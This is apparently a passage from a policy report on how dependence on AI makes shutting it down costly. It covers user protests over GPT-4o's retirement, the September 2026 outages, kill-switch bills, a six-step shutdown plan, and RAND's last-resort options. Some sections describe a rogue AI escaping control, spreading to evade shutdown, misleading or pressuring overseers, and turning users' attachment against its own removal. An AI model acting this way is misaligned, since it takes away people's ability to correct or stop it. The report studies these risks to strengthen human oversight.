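*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Nearly 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust or an emotional bond, 28% cited the lack of an equal replacement, and only 11% cited personalised help or a shared history of working together, a category that included help with jobs and studies. Of the posts Wu could interpret, 2% were mainly about alternatives. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, so the percentages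 may be imprecise.

Both studies probably overstate how common attachment was among users in general, because someone who had only lost a convenient tool could switch to GPT-5 without posting about it. Lai's posts also came from only 381 accounts. But the posts are good evidence of who resists the withdrawal of a model. Attachment was the more common motive among these posters, which fits Sourbut's guess about early resistance to unplugging AI.

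Some of the protesters were defending a model its own developer had criticised. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and later advertised GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. Wu records that in November an OpenAI employee publicly called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern in itself, because a model that is very good at responding to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Training a model to please users might be enough to cause this, even if the model does not intend it.

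Attachment also protects a model in a way that economic dependence does not, because competition does little to weaken it. A customer who needs code written can get it from a better model, which is why Claude was replaceable at the Pentagon. But somebody who thinks of one model as a friend doesn't regard a more capable one as a substitute.

GPT-4o's protection, however, lasted only six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another revolt by users, and Wu found that protest posts peaked around the day of the removal. OpenAI removed the model despite the protests. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, but they were too small a part of OpenAI's business to change its decision. The removal was incomplete, though. OpenAI's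 *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that software developers could still reach a version of GPT-4o through the company's programming interface.

OpenAI overcame the resistance partly by waiting. It restored the model, improved the replacement, and removed the old model once most people had moved on. This is a sensible way to retire a harmless product. But if people suspected a model of working against them, waiting would expose them to it for another six months, during which it could keep talking to its most loyal defenders.

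### Three services fail on the same morning

The outages on 3 September 2026 were not deliberate. They began at about 9:30 a.m. in New York, early in the working day there and mid-afternoon in much of Europe. The table gives times in UTC, four hours ahead of New York.

| Service | Errors began | How long they lasted | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 2 hours 50 minutes | An "infrastructure issue", with no details |
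| Grok | 13:30 | About 3.5 hours for some services | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 | 34 minutes, then a second period of errors | A routing error |

The causes and the outage times for OpenAI come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). The times for Claude come from a copy of Anthropic's incident log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and the start time for Grok comes from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not acknowledge a fault.

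Nobody has established a common cause. The company that runs Grok apologised to "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage, so the centre served other businesses too, but there is no proof that its failure brought down Claude or ChatGPT. CircleID notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare, whose networks carry much of the internet's traffic, reported no major faults at the time.

*Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that single outages are common but all three services rarely fail together. If each service were down 1% of the time and their failures were unrelated, all three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year. At that rate, 34 minutes of overlap would take more than sixty years to accumulate. This is a reason to suspect a link, though not evidence for any particular one. Failures can also cluster without a shared fault, for example because all the services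 are busiest at the same time of day.

There seems to be no published estimate of how much work people lost. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India, but these counts don't show how much each person's work was disrupted, if at all. The Italian studies give a rough lower figure. If a programmer is 6.4% less productive without AI, they lose about 12 minutes' work in a three-hour outage. But programmers in 2026 hand over far more of their work to AI than they did in 2023. One whose agents write nearly all the code might lose most of the three hours, unless they had other work to do.

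### Preparing to lose an AI

Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, observes that staff can keep working when a company's task-tracking system fails and fill in the records later, but that part of the work stops when a team has built its work around an AI service and that service fails. Cornelißen thinks the usual precaution, a second supplier, failed on 3 September, though the timing of the outages suggests that it failed only in part. ChatGPT's errors began 77 minutes after Claude's, so a Claude customer who could switch immediately would have had over an hour of work from ChatGPT.

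Cornelißen recommends a fallback that runs on different infrastructure, that staff have already tried, and that they can turn on without rewriting any code. Switching takes minutes if the address of the AI service is in a settings file, but it can take half a day, longer than the outage, if the address is written into the code. The most independent fallback is a model on the company's own computers. It will be weaker than the best hosted models, but Cornelißen considers it good enough for summaries, draft tests and most everyday work.

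An ordered shutdown would call for different precautions from an outage. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for one now that members of the US Congress have proposed bills to require such switches. An outage disables particular servers, whereas an order might apply to a model wherever it runs. A company that buys the same model through two cloud providers is therefore protected against an outage but not against such an order. It would need a model from another developer or, if the order covered every advanced model, people and older software to do the work.

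Staff can do a lot with older procedures if they still know them. In June 2017, malware destroyed most of the computer systems of Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping company. The company took ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. According to its chairman, staff meanwhile handled about 80% of the normal volume by hand. They could do this because they already understood the work the computers had been doing, which nobody could have taught them in those ten days.

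Skills like these disappear when nobody teaches them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, because ships had satellite positioning, and started again in 2015, partly out of fear that an enemy could disable the satellites. It still had people who could teach the subject, but a profession that waited a generation might have nobody left who could. The Italian programmers had barely begun to depend on ChatGPT, so their quick recovery doesn't show how people would cope if they had learned their trade with AI and never worked without it.

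Rehearsals keep procedures and skills in use. They also measure how much harm a shutdown would do, which firms might otherwise overestimate, as German companies did with the loss of Russian gas. A hospital that ran one ward without AI for a week would learn which tasks stopped and which only became slower. If the results were reassuring, warnings about a shutdown would be less likely to frighten its managers.

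### Why few firms may prepare

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that preparation can be a competitive advantage. Jackson expects accidents to be a normal result of adding AI agents to complicated systems with little slack, since a fault can spread before anyone understands it. The long-run outcome therefore depends on AI's benefits minus the damage. In Jackson's illustration, a country that adopts advanced AI later than its rival but suffers 5% less damage eventually overtakes it.

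The strength of this argument depends on the amount of damage. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the leader starts five years early. If damage wipes out 95 of the leader's benefits each year, it keeps 5. Its rival loses 90.25, keeps 9.75, and catches up a little over five years after starting. But if the leader loses only 20 a year, it keeps 80 and the rival keeps 81, so the rival takes 400 years to catch up. While accidents do little damage compared with AI's benefits, a firm or country that ignores Jackson's advice loses almost nothing to its competitors.

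Jackson is mainly concerned with damage that AI causes, such as agents deleting a company's code, and less with losing access to AI. Preparing for a loss of access faces a similar difficulty. Suppose a firm loses €1 million of output for every 40-hour week without AI, and a fallback costing €100,000 a year would prevent 80% of this loss. The fallback would save €60,000 in a three-hour outage, so it would pay for itself only if there were at least two such outages a year. It would save €3.2 million if the firm lost access for four weeks, so it would be worth having even if this happened only once in 32 years.

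The best reason to prepare is the possibility of a long removal, which almost no firm has experienced. Managers who judge by outages like the one in September may reasonably decide that preparation isn't worth much money, and Cornelißen agrees that three hours don't justify rebuilding anything. Firms also have no financial reason to consider the benefit to everyone else, because no customer gets paid for making an AI easier to switch off.

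No published survey seems to show how many firms have a tested plan for losing access to AI. The nearest figure for 2026 is from a Deloitte survey, cited by Jackson, which found that only one in five companies already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Supervising agents is different from working without them, but a firm that hasn't settled who supervises its agents is unlikely to have practised doing their work, so the share with tested plans may well be below a fifth.

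### From hours to months

A team that loses three hours of work can catch up by working 10% longer for 30 hours, or about four days. If it lost a month of work, or 160 hours, it would have to work 10% longer for ten months. Catching up is only possible for work that can be delayed, such as writing a report, and not for work like treating hospital emergencies.

Users also behave differently if they expect the service to return. On 3 September most people could wait, because outages usually end within hours. They had no reason to hire staff, cancel orders or change suppliers. If the service were removed with no end date, everyone would have to make those decisions at the same time. Some would go bankrupt or lose contracts, which doesn't happen in an outage of a few hours.

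People still had other AI in all three cases. Italians had Copilot, ChatGPT users had GPT-5, and on 3 September companies could still use models on their own computers. The cases therefore show how much people depended on one model or a few services, but almost nothing about how much they depend on AI as a whole. A company could learn more by running one department without any AI for three months, but it would lose output and still wouldn't find out how the department would manage if its suppliers, customers and bank had lost their AI too.

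## Legal powers to switch AI off

Italy's regulator could block ChatGPT in 2023 because European privacy law already gave it that power. People who claim that we can always switch off a dangerous AI assume that somebody has a similar power over it and would use it. A company can switch off a model on its own servers at any time. But if the company refuses, or has lost control of the model, officials need a law that lets them intervene.

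In 2026 American and British politicians tried to write laws for switching AI off. California's governor cited dozens of incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), members of Congress cited a breach involving OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, where developers share AI models.

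### What the proposals would allow

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. California's recommendations followed on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues from several parties proposed adding a clause, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), to a cyber security bill. By early September, members of the House of Lords were also calling for emergency powers, which they considered a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, 2026). The government rejected the idea on 11 September. It had already proposed a different power (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List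 of Amendments*, 2026).

| | US bill | California | British MPs' clause | British government's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | State officials | A secretary of state | A secretary of state |
| Trigger | A "covered incident", such as an AI hiding its actions from monitors | An emergency | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI has helped to compromise important computer systems and that this poses a catastrophic risk | A risk to national security from a supplier's products |
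| What stops | A company's model, for some or all users | A company's models | AI systems or whole data centres | The use of those products by essential services |
| Duty to weigh harm to users | When writing the rules, but not when giving an order | None announced | None | The order must be proportionate to its aim |
| Status | Introduced in July, not passed | Recommendation only | Rejected by the government in September | Before the House of Lords in September |

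The US bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The Secretary could give an order once an AI had resisted a lawful shutdown, concealed its capabilities or intentions from a monitoring system, or done something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of damage. The Secretary could also give one if an AI had pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which is close to the definition of a misaligned AI. Officials could therefore act before a disaster, but only after finding that one of these incidents had occurred.

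The bill excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. It is unclear whether this exclusion would cover an AI that escaped from a test, although an escaped AI is no longer in the controlled environment that such testing normally requires.

An order could require the company to stop running the model, cut off particular accounts or shut the model down for everyone. The company would have to keep the model's weights, so the shutdown would be reversible. It would also have to warn users as far as practicable and let officials check that it had complied.

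Users' losses matter mainly when officials write the rules. Officials would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing the model down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. But an emergency order need only be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. In the break-even rule's terms, officials would have to consider *C* in each annual update of the rules but could ignore it when issuing an order.

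The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The shutdown requirement covered only models that developers controlled, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed, so it did not extend to copies that other people had downloaded.

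In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown duty for AI companies. The expert report that shaped a much narrower law the following year did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. Newsom has now recommended going further than that shutdown duty by letting the state order a shutdown itself. Companies would also need verified shutdown procedures. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that officials could use the power against systems they deemed dangerous.

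Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor and legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law. Congress could also block those laws. A draft federal bill from June would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Grande (2026) reported in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state could argue that shutting down a model already in use is unrelated to its development, but a court might disagree.

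The British MPs' clause would let ministers make regulations for shutting down AI systems or entire data centres. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communications and hold regular drills. If an operator disobeyed, officials could close the site or turn off its systems themselves. The operator could then ask the High Court for compensation, but its customers could not. Ministers would have to explain each shutdown to Parliament within seven days.

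The dangers that would justify a shutdown under this clause include large-scale disruption to essential services. If those services relied on the AI, shutting it down could cause the same kind of disruption. The clause does not require ministers to compare the disruption from a shutdown with the disruption it is meant to prevent.

The British government's own amendment applies to customers instead. A minister could order a power company, for example, to stop using a supplier's product or to disable it. The amendment isn't specific to AI, but it seems to cover a model from a foreign company. The customer would get a reasonable time to comply, and ministers would normally consult both the customer and the supplier first. This would allow a gradual removal like the Pentagon's removal of Claude. Gradual removal would work for a supplier that customers can replace, but it would not stop the AI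 from running elsewhere.

### Six steps from monitoring to cutting the power

Officials also need a practical way to carry out a shutdown. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper published on 28 October, describes six steps for stopping an AI that has escaped control in the United States.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
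| Detect and monitor the AI | Its developer or the company using it | People may not notice the problem |
| Disconnect it and withdraw its access voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | They may not know everything it can reach |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies may be running elsewhere |
| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator may refuse or be out of reach |
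| Force network companies to disconnect it | Several private companies | Officials would have to reach all of them, under untested laws |
| Cut off grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | The site may have backup power, or the AI may be running abroad |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to data centres quickly. If the companies would not act, officials would realistically need a court order, which takes time. A power cut might not work anyway, because in two recent events data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

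Officials would also have to find where the AI is running. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the AI could run at many sites that are smaller and less visible than those where developers train their best models. If the AI could move to other computers faster than officials could find it and issue an order, cutting the power would probably be useless. For an AI that has spread widely, RAND has studied more drastic measures, such as shutting down the internet or using an electromagnetic pulse.

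The paper is mainly about a moderately dangerous AI that its developer cannot shut down but that runs on hardware officials can identify. In a much worse emergency, people might quickly set the legal obstacles aside. Clearer law would therefore help most when the danger is serious but limited. Losses from the shutdown itself are also most likely to affect the decision in that case, because the expected loss from leaving the AI on is smaller. For example, a shared data centre may serve many companies that have nothing to do with the AI, and they would lose the use of its computers too.

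The steps can also fail together. A capable AI might mislead or pressure the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or leave them disagreeing about whether it had escaped control. The six steps therefore provide less protection than they would if each could fail only by chance.

Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals settle who should decide to stop an AI but neglect how anyone would do it. This is partly unfair to the US bill, which would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models and would let officials inspect that capability. But the bill's emergency orders can only go to the company responsible for the model, and the bill provides no other way to stop the AI if that company has lost control of it.

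In one of the paper's examples, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, modifies it and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The original developer has no control over the modified copy. The firm would probably earn too little for the US bill to cover it, unless officials widened the definition. The bill would also give companies up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is far too long if officials are to stop an AI before it spreads.

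The British MPs' clause deals with more of these problems, because it requires drills and lets officials turn off systems directly. But in practice it could only apply to data centres in Britain.

### Britain's reason for refusing

When the government rejected the proposed kill switch, the Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). It argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if people could still access or develop the same systems in other countries (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

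Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, found the decision understandable. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports his view that one country's switch would be largely ineffective unless AI providers and the operators of the whole infrastructure cooperated. The headline says Parliament had rejected the switch, but according to the article itself, Parliament had not yet voted.

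The government's argument is strong if most of the danger comes from abroad. Suppose the figures from the first break-even example applied to Britain, so that switching AI off was worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeded 1.25%. If nine-tenths of the danger came from copies in other countries, a British shutdown could remove only a tenth of it. The chance that the shutdown prevented the disaster would fall from 80% to 8%, and the threshold would rise to 12.5%.

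The argument is much weaker if an AI in a British data centre is attacking British hospitals. Turning it off could end most of the danger whatever other countries did, so the threshold would stay at 1.25%. Similar models in America would be a poor reason to leave it running. The MPs' clause would cover this kind of emergency.

The government also gave a reason not to use the power in some cases, but that isn't necessarily a reason not to have it. Preparing for a shutdown with equipment and drills costs far less than carrying one out. If countries ever agreed to switch off a dangerous AI together, each government would need the legal authority to do its part. A joint shutdown will be harder to carry out if every government refuses to create that authority because a shutdown by one country would achieve little.

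Competition seems to explain the refusal better than dependence does. The government objected that AI would continue elsewhere, not that British hospitals or businesses could not cope without it. But dependence makes the competitive problem worse, because a country that uses AI heavily would lose more by acting alone.

Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposed powers but thought they would solve only half of the national security problem while British firms relied on foreign technology, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security*. Boost's company would gain if they bought more from British suppliers. In June the House of Commons had voted 255 to 77 against requiring a government strategy on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and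 Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records.

More than 70 MPs and peers also asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). A ban would avoid the difficulty of shutting down a superintelligence that people already relied on. But a British ban could not stop other countries from building a superintelligence, so the argument about acting alone also applies here.

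### Who might misuse the power

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when this would be justified. The US bill nominally settles all three questions, but its criteria for when a shutdown is justified are very broad. An AI counts as out of control if it pursues an unintended goal, and the bill's examples include disobeying an instruction in a context related to critical infrastructure. A model that ignored a power company's instructions for a routine report might qualify. If officials read the bill that way, they could find grounds to act against almost any large AI company.

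A government with the power to shut down AI could use it to punish a company it disliked. The courts in the Anthropic case disagreed about whether the Trump administration had already punished a company it disliked. An emergency shutdown could do much more damage to a company than losing military contracts. It could also take away a service that millions of people use to find information, perhaps just before an election.

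The bill provides some protection against this. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on every order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. But the request to reconsider would not suspend the order, and five days without an answer would count as a refusal.

A good reason to keep a shutdown order in force during an appeal is that a dangerous AI could use the time to do more harm. A fairer law might let officials act at once but make the order expire after a few days unless a court renewed it. The court could then check whether officials had real evidence without delaying the shutdown. This check would be harder if the evidence were secret or if judges could not tell whether the AI was still dangerous.

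A company might also disobey. The bill's highest fine for defying an emergency order would be $20 million a day. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its AI would take in more than the fine each day, so it might find paying cheaper than a long shutdown. OpenAI's revenue was already above this level in 2025. Fines alone might therefore not deter the companies whose models people depend on most. The bill would also let the government seek a court order, and executives who defied one could face jail.

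### Who would pay for a shutdown

TechRepublic reports that businesses using the most advanced models worry about whether they could keep operating after a shutdown order. The US bill would require no minimum notice and give them no compensation. If 50 million people each lost $10 worth of work a day because one model was unavailable, the shutdown would cost $500 million a day, five times the damage that could trigger it.

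The order might still be justified, because its purpose is to prevent further harm, and an AI that has done $100 million of damage might do far more if it keeps running. But if the model has caused a single accident that is unlikely to happen again, suspending one feature, as the bill's milder measures would allow, may be better than cutting off every user. It would be easier to judge which measure was proportionate if officials also had to estimate how much each order would harm users, either before issuing it or, if there was no time, soon afterwards.

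Supporters of a kill switch can also reply that businesses could reduce their losses by planning how to keep operating through a shutdown. The US bill partly supports this by providing for backups and earlier versions. But it regulates the companies that provide AI, so it would not require a hospital to keep staff who could work without AI.

### Whether law or dependence is the greater obstacle

As of late 2026, the main obstacles to a forced shutdown are legal and organisational. Colgan and colleagues found that American officials lacked a fast, lawful way to cut an AI's power and might not know where it was running. The British government doubted that a national switch would work. Neither argued that people needed AI too much to turn it off. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which half of American adults favoured pausing AI development, which suggests that a government might find public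 support for strong measures. However, a pause in development would not take away the AI people already use.

The harm a shutdown would do to users still matters indirectly. An AI company may refuse to shut down its system for fear of losing customers, and those customers may lobby against giving officials the power to force a shutdown. Newsom's veto and the British refusal show that proposals for such powers can be defeated politically before an emergency arises, though neither decision proves that dependence was the reason.

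Legislators could remove many of the legal obstacles within a year or two, but dependence would probably keep growing while they debated. Officials given the power to switch AI off in 2027 might be willing to use it then, but their successors in 2040 could be afraid to use it if hospitals and electric utilities could no longer work without AI.

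## RAND's study of last-resort measures

Cutting the power to one data centre won't stop an AI that is running in thousands of other places. People would have to stop it everywhere, probably by damaging networks and power supplies they also need. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an off switch works only if people can use it "without creating an even greater hazard", and a worldwide measure could easily create one.

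Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), written for the RAND Corporation, examines three last-resort measures: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue AI. Vermeer chose them because the United States might be able to use them on its own, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He told Vox that people often "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), AI companies are building emergency brakes, but researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

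The RAND paper considers only an extreme case, in which an AI outside human control has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens imminent catastrophe. It also assumes that the AI can keep running without human maintenance, which may not be possible for years or decades. The table summarises Vermeer's judgements, which are given in words rather than probabilities.

| | Electromagnetic pulse | Internet shutdown | AI built to fight the first |
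|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Destroy the electronics the AI needs | Stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating | Use up the AI's computing power, or delete it |
| Harm to people | Massive, especially to the electricity supply | Severe disruption of essential services | Less than the others, unless the new AI escapes control |
| Chance of success | Highly uncertain, and perhaps not viable at all | Unlikely to work fully | Uncertain, but better than the others |
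| Risk of war | Nuclear retaliation | No estimate | No estimate |

### Nuclear explosions to disable computers

A nuclear explosion high above the ground creates a pulse that can damage electronics and power lines over a huge area without directly injuring anyone below. Vermeer thinks this could be worth doing only if four conditions were met. The pulse would have to damage enough of the AI's equipment, the United States would need enough weapons, the damage to the AI would have to be greater than the damage to people's ability to survive and fight it, and other nuclear powers would have to hold back. Vermeer considers this combination extremely unlikely, especially if the pulse had to reach the whole world.

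Nobody can find out how much damage an electromagnetic pulse would do without setting one off. Buildings weaken the pulse, and one with metal walls and no windows would cut the field inside to a tenth of its strength. Large data centres may be well shielded like this. Power lines are more exposed, so the pulse might do more to cut off people's electricity than to destroy the AI's computers. Data centres often have backup power, which most homes lack. If the AI had shielded robots or stored copies of itself, it could recover while people still lacked the computers and communications they needed to fight it.

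The number of explosions needed is another obstacle. In Vermeer's extreme example, covering a tenth of the world's land with strong electromagnetic pulses would take about 150 nuclear explosions. This would look like the start of a nuclear war to the countries below, and even allies might retaliate. The United States could try to explain its purpose first, but other governments would have to believe the explanation within hours, while an AI might be interfering with their communications.

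People would suffer even if nobody retaliated. In 2008 the EMP Commission, which Congress had set up to study such attacks, warned that many people in cities and suburbs might die for lack of basic necessities. One reason, according to Government Executive's *Commission finds U.S. vulnerable to electromagnetic pulse attack* (2008), was that American factories no longer made some critical parts of the electrical system, and getting them could take a year even in normal times. The commission was considering an attack on one country, but after a worldwide pulse there might be no undamaged country left to send replacements.

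Food would also run short. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models crop yields after a worldwide failure of electricity and industry, using data on how harvests vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. Yields of maize, rice, soya and wheat would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers rationed their remaining supplies. After those ran out, the fall would be 35% to 48%.

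These crops provide 57% of the calories people eat, so the later losses would remove between a fifth and just over a quarter of all calories, even if every other food were unaffected. People could eat some of the maize and soya now fed to animals. But the model leaves out modern crop varieties, so it probably understates the fall in yields. *No Place to Hide*, a review of how different regions would cope with global catastrophes, adds that a long blackout would also disrupt the storage and transport of food.

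Suppose the pulses would cost people ten years of world output and had a 20% chance of stopping the AI. By the break-even rule, they would never be worthwhile against a disaster costing 20 years of output, and would be worthwhile against one costing 200 years only if the chance of disaster were above 25%.

### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new computers and to prevent its existing copies from working together. Those copies would keep running, so people would still have to find and remove them, and organise this without the internet.

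Vermeer doubts that anyone could shut down the internet completely. It has no central switch, and traffic can take many routes. The United States would need companies and governments in other countries to cooperate, or would have to coerce them. A clever AI might also find connections that people had missed. Some methods would hurt people more than the AI. For example, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses exists mainly for human convenience, and an AI could use the numbers directly.

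Vermeer discusses retaliation only for the pulse, but a forced shutdown could also provoke a conflict. If the United States seized control of foreign networks or cut undersea cables, other governments could reasonably treat this as an attack, and they would have fewer ways to ask what was happening.

Iran offers some evidence of what an internet shutdown costs. According to SBS (2026), access to the global internet fell to about 1% of its earlier level shortly after the war there began in February 2026, and the outage became the longest nationwide one on record. ThePrint's *Iran's 70-day internet blackout cripples businesses, threatens mass layoffs* (2026) puts the loss at more than $2.6 billion, or about $37 million a day. IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day* cites an official of Iran's chamber of commerce who gave a similar figure for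 direct losses. The official said that indirect losses brought the total to $80 million a day and that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses faced ruin.

The similar estimates may not be independent. ASL19 (2026), a group that helps Iranians get round censorship, traced one to a January statement by the communications minister, who put the damage to the digital economy at 5 trillion tomans (about $38 million) a day. It is unclear how officials calculated this figure.

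Iran's economy produces very roughly $1 billion a day, so a daily loss of $37 million is about 4% of output, and $80 million is about 8%. A country can survive losses of that size for months, but Iranians still had a slow domestic network for a few basic services and could trade with the rest of the world, which stayed online. A global shutdown would remove both advantages. Vermeer warns that it could disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control, the armed forces and the systems that run power and water supplies, with the harm depending on which of them failed and for how long.

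### Why these measures do more harm each year

In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. In Hawaii, 1,400 kilometres away, some street lights failed, burglar alarms went off and a telecommunications relay station was damaged. The EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2004) describes these effects and warns that American vulnerability was "increasing daily" as people relied more on electronics. Even in 1962, an explosion closer to Hawaii would have done more damage, but hardly any shops, hospitals or water companies there needed a computer to operate at the time.

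In the model by Moersdorf and colleagues, yields fall by up to 75% in parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia, where farming relies heavily on industry, and by much less in most African countries. A country that adopts more machinery and fertiliser therefore has more to lose from a pulse, even though its normal harvests are larger.

The frequency, duration and financial cost of internet shutdowns have also risen markedly over the past decade, according to the telecoms company Vodafone, which says governments imposed at least 313 of them in 52 countries in 2025. The total cost would have risen even without greater dependence, because there were more shutdowns and they lasted longer. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that recent accidental failures have cost the United States more than $6 billion.

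AI adds to this problem because an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown would affect trusted AI systems as well as the dangerous one. If hospitals and power companies came to rely on AI, destroying one misaligned model this way could also cut them off from every other model they used.

People could reduce the harm by protecting their equipment, and the EMP Commission thought the cost would be modest. But shielding the power grid would also keep the AI's data centres running, and shielding the data centres would protect its computers. Stocks of food and medicine, or hand-operated water pumps, would help people without helping the AI.

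In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Peter Barnett (2026) thinks that even the measures RAND examined might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against an electromagnetic pulse. Barnett would rather give governments the means to stop dangerous models from being trained. People could then keep using existing AI systems, so restraint would require them to give up much less. Vermeer also concludes that prevention is essential, because none of the three measures could be relied on if prevention failed.

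### An AI built to fight the first

The third measure is a rival AI, and Vermeer describes two versions of it. "Digital vermin" would spread to the same computers as the rogue AI and use up their processing power. A "hunter/killer AI" would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would be specialised tools with little or no freedom to act by themselves.

A hunter AI would need to get into many computers, defeat an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control. Vermeer thinks getting into many computers is realistic, because the rogue AI would presumably have shown that an AI could do it. Defeating the rogue AI may conflict with staying under human control. A hunter might lose if it had to wait for human permission and its opponent didn't, but giving it enough freedom to win might make it the next threat. An off switch would help after the rogue AI was defeated, but Vermeer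 treats it as optional for the digital vermin because the rogue AI might find and use it.

Vermeer sees one possible advantage for the hunter, which might make up for the restrictions on it. Its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from many hacked machines. But an AI that people depended on would already run in large data centres with their owners' permission, so the hunter would have much less of an advantage over it.

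Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two measures, although they remain highly speculative. Researchers would have to show through tests in advance that a hunter could win and that it would stop when told to. Once an AI was spreading, there might be no time for these tests, and the AI might be able to interfere with them. Vermeer therefore calls for research and for planning with other countries before any crisis. Prior agreement would be especially important for a program that entered computers abroad, because a government that had not been warned might mistake it for a cyberattack.

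The order of the measures would also matter. Vermeer suggests releasing the hunter first, restricting the internet next, and keeping the pulse as an absolute last resort. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the RAND paper before publication, thinks people should first cut the AI off from the infrastructure it needs. A hunter would be more useful afterwards, for removing copies that might be dormant on phones and home computers. But a hunter can't spread through a network that people have switched off, so under Gruetzemacher's order they would have to load it onto those devices another way or reconnect them a few at a time.

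Such plans would be hard to keep from the AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI (2025)* warns that developers train AI on public discussions of how to counter it. The paper recommends preparing dedicated teams and resources in advance, and doubts that threats of punishment would deter a powerful AI that had escaped human control. Gruetzemacher expects deterrence to work if people could survive their own countermeasures. That seems plausible if the AI plans ahead and could still lose, unless it expects leaders to refuse to wreck their own power supply.

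### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

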